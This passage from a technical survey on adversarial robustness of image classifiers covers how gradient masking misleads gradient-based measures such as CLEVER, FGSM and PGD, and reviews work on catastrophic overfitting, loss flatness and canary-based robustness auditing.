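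If every input had its network's average critical epsilon, the averages would stay the same, but slope would not predict which inputs within a network are more vulnerable.

Pooling inputs from several networks doesn't solve the problem. The nine inputs form 36 pairs, 27 of which compare inputs from different networks. The slope ranks those 27 correctly and the other nine incorrectly, which gives a tau of 0.5. A study that pooled its inputs this way would report a moderate positive correlation, even though the slope fails within every network.

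### A staircase that hides the gradient

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how a network can have no visible gradient and still be easy to fool. Take an ordinary, vulnerable network g and round every pixel value before it enters the network:

f(x) = g(h(x)), where h(x) = ceil(255x)/255

The function h is a staircase, flat except at its jumps. A small enough change to a pixel value between two jumps does not change the output, so the gradient of f at a random point is zero. But 8-bit images have pixel values that are multiples of 1/255, and h leaves them unchanged. So f and g classify all such images identically, and any 8-bit adversarial example for g also fools f.

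All the gradient-based measurements fail in the same way. The slope is zero, and so is every gradient that CLEVER samples, so CLEVER's estimate of the safe distance rises to its cap, R. FGSM multiplies epsilon by the sign of zero and returns the original image. PGD has no direction to follow either. A researcher comparing slopes with FGSM results would find that they agree perfectly, with no input appearing vulnerable on either measure.

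CLEVER applies only to functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function doesn't have, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a narrow, steep ramp. The resulting function has a finite Lipschitz constant, which grows as the ramps narrow, but random samples rarely land on a ramp.

For images, the ramps would have to be extremely narrow for CLEVER's samples to miss them. In Goodfellow's illustration, ramps fill a fifth of each step, so about 600 of the 3,072 values in a small colour image would lie on a ramp. If ramps filled only a hundred-billionth of each step, the chance that any of CLEVER's 512,000 samples had a nonzero gradient would be about 1.6%. A ramp that narrow is much smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1, so on a computer it would behave like a jump.

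Rounding can also hide gradients without any staircase. A sigmoid unit outputs 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for an input z. At z = 20, the output rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point. The computer then calculates the derivative, output × (1 − output), as zero. Goodfellow warns that CLEVER does not indicate when this happens, so a user can't tell a robust network from one whose gradients have vanished.

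### How the extensions of CLEVER handle masking

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replies that CLEVER uses the scores before the softmax, which avoids saturation in the final probabilities. CLEVER also samples gradients at many points, which helps if masking affects only a small area around the input. Neither point fully answers the objection, because sigmoid units inside the network can still saturate and the staircase is flat almost everywhere.

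For the staircase, they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The image passes through h as usual, but the gradient calculation treats h as if its output equalled its input, so it uses the gradient of g at the rounded image. The same substitution would give FGSM a useful direction again.

Weng and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet with 100 ImageNet images. They added one of two transformations that mask gradients, either reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 or applying JPEG compression. The table gives the average CLEVER scores in Euclidean distance.

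| Target class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely wrong class | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random wrong class | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely class | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

The scores fell by 19% to 28% instead of rising to the cap, so the masked network no longer appeared more robust under CLEVER. These percentages are averages, so they don't show whether the scores still ranked the images correctly.

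BPDA works only if the evaluator knows that the transformation exists, can separate it from the rest of the network, and has reason to think its output stays close to its input. Weng and colleagues accept this and describe CLEVER as a tool for people with full access to the network. Goodfellow also allowed that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates to a user who knows where the gradient disappears and can remove the cause.

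The same paper extends CLEVER to use curvature for networks whose scores have second derivatives. The guaranteed distance is given by the Quad-CLEVER formula, with the curvature in one direction replaced by the worst curvature within radius R, and is capped at R.

On a seven-layer CIFAR network, the new score was higher than the original for 82% of images when the target was the most likely wrong class, but for only 24% when the target was random. All the average scores were far below the distances the Carlini-Wagner attack needed. The new score doesn't help with gradient masking, because a staircase function hides the curvature as well as the gradient.

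### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking can also develop by accident when a network trains on FGSM examples. The network may suddenly lose its resistance to PGD while still resisting FGSM, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) credits Wong and colleagues with identifying it in 2020.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse closely in a ResNet18 network training on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8/255. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training data. Another run, with frequent checkpoints, shows what changed over 100 batches of training images:

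| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. FGSM was therefore no longer moving images in a direction useful to PGD. A weak version of PGD could also miss the problem. When Pan used only three steps of 2/255, accuracy under attack rose to 86% while accuracy under the ten-step attack collapsed.

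Teymourian and colleagues found that a collapsed network can still be vulnerable to FGSM at a smaller epsilon. Their network, trained at 8/255, lost much of its accuracy at 2/255 but kept most of it at 6/255. They explain that the network learns to classify images correctly at the distance used in training, while a misclassified region forms between those images and the originals. A full-size FGSM step jumps over this region, but PGD can stop inside it.

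These images would count as resistant if tested only at 8/255, but a search for the critical epsilon that starts near zero could find the region.

Researchers don't agree on what causes the collapse. Pan argues that the network's weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss but destroys robustness. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes the collapse to the narrow range of directions in one-step attacks and compares FGSM perturbations to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. These accounts are compatible, since the first describes how the weights move and the second describes what the network learns.

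The collapse can be avoided. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with FGSM at an epsilon of 8 ended with almost no resistance to PGD. But training remained stable at epsilons below 24 when FGSM was used to fine-tune only the bias terms of a pretrained network, and below 16 when it was used to fine-tune small added modules.

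Pan also found that, of 1,000 validation images, those with the smallest logit margins before the collapse tended to lose their resistance first. The margin therefore gave some indication of which images would become vulnerable, even though FGSM no longer revealed their vulnerability. A second, independently trained network lost resistance on the images in a similar order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.48.

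### When the slope and FGSM are wrong together

Suppose a network with partial gradient masking classifies 100 images correctly. FGSM fools it on the 40 images with steep gradients and fails on the 60 with gradients near zero. PGD, which can escape the flat area around an image after a random start, succeeds on the same 40 and on 50 of the other 60.

The slope perfectly predicts which images are vulnerable to FGSM, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for PGD is 0.72 if all the steep images share one slope and all the flat images share another. More importantly, 60 images are safe according to both the slope and FGSM, but 50 of them are vulnerable to PGD, so a low slope is not good evidence of robustness here.

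Comparing FGSM with PGD would expose this kind of masking, and catastrophic overfitting too if PGD takes enough steps. It wouldn't expose the staircase, because PGD also needs a gradient. The Boundary attack, which uses only the network's decisions, could still find adversarial examples there.

### Flat near the input, steep farther away

A low slope can also mislead without gradient masking, because it describes only the area close to the input. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) proved that a form of flatness limits how much the loss can rise near an input, but not farther away. Their measure of flatness is the curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights, rather than the input gradient. The two are related because both become small when the network is confident.

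Multiplying a ResNet-18's last-layer weights by up to 50 made the network flatter without retraining. The loss then stayed almost constant along the path of an attack until it suddenly rose. The distance at which it rose differed between images and was usually larger for images where the original network was flatter.

Multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change any decision, so the flatter network is no harder to fool. But if the factor is large enough, FGSM can fail. An input with a margin of 4 has a margin of 200 after multiplication by 50, and the probability of the wrong class is then about e^(−200), which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. The computed loss gradient is then also zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged at every epsilon. Computing the gradient from the margin instead of the loss avoids this.

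Walter and colleagues also measured flatness along PGD attacks. The loss surface became sharper near the decision boundary, then almost completely flat on the other side, where the network was confident in the wrong class. Finlay and colleagues found that attacked images have large gradients, but their attacks searched for small perturbations, which end near the boundary. PGD with a fixed epsilon can continue well past it. A small gradient therefore doesn't show that an image is unaltered or that the network has classified it correctly.

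### The weakest inputs behind an average

Even an accurate measure of average robustness can hide very vulnerable inputs. Two networks could both have 50% accuracy at an epsilon of 8/255, with one failing on its vulnerable images only above 7/255 and the other failing on them at 1/255. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, argue that evaluators should search for the weakest cases deliberately. They choose training images with the lowest value of

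m(x) − ε · ‖∇m(x)‖₁

which is the linear prediction of the margin after an FGSM step. It is negative exactly when the margin-to-slope ratio is below epsilon. They give each chosen image, called a canary, the label of the most likely wrong class and train a new network. If the network learns the false label, they test whether PGD can push the image back to its true one.

On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, an ordinary attack at 8/255 succeeded on 36.8% of correctly classified images. The canary attack succeeded on 91.1% of canaries whose false label the network had learned. The gap was smaller with TRADES, where the ordinary rate was 38.7% and the canary rate was 64.3%.

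These rates measure different things because ordinary attacks push an image away from its true class, while the attack on a canary pushes it toward the class it resembles. The network has also learned the canary's false label even though similar images are labelled differently, which probably makes that decision easier to reverse. The 91.1% therefore shows that a network can have very fragile decisions, but not that 91.1% of the lowest-scoring images would be vulnerable if they were correctly labelled.

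A comparison of selection methods on the TRADES network helps to separate the effects:

| How the canaries were chosen | Network learned the false label | Attack restored the true label |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| Smallest margin | 23.0% | 62.6% |
| Smallest predicted margin after FGSM | 98.0% | 64.3% |

Adding the slope made the network much more likely to learn the false label, but it raised the attack's success rate by only 1.7 percentage points over the margin alone. With about 115 learned canaries in the smallest-margin group, this difference could easily be chance. A more direct test would leave the labels unchanged, rank ordinary test images by the same score, and check whether the lowest-ranked images have the smallest critical epsilons.
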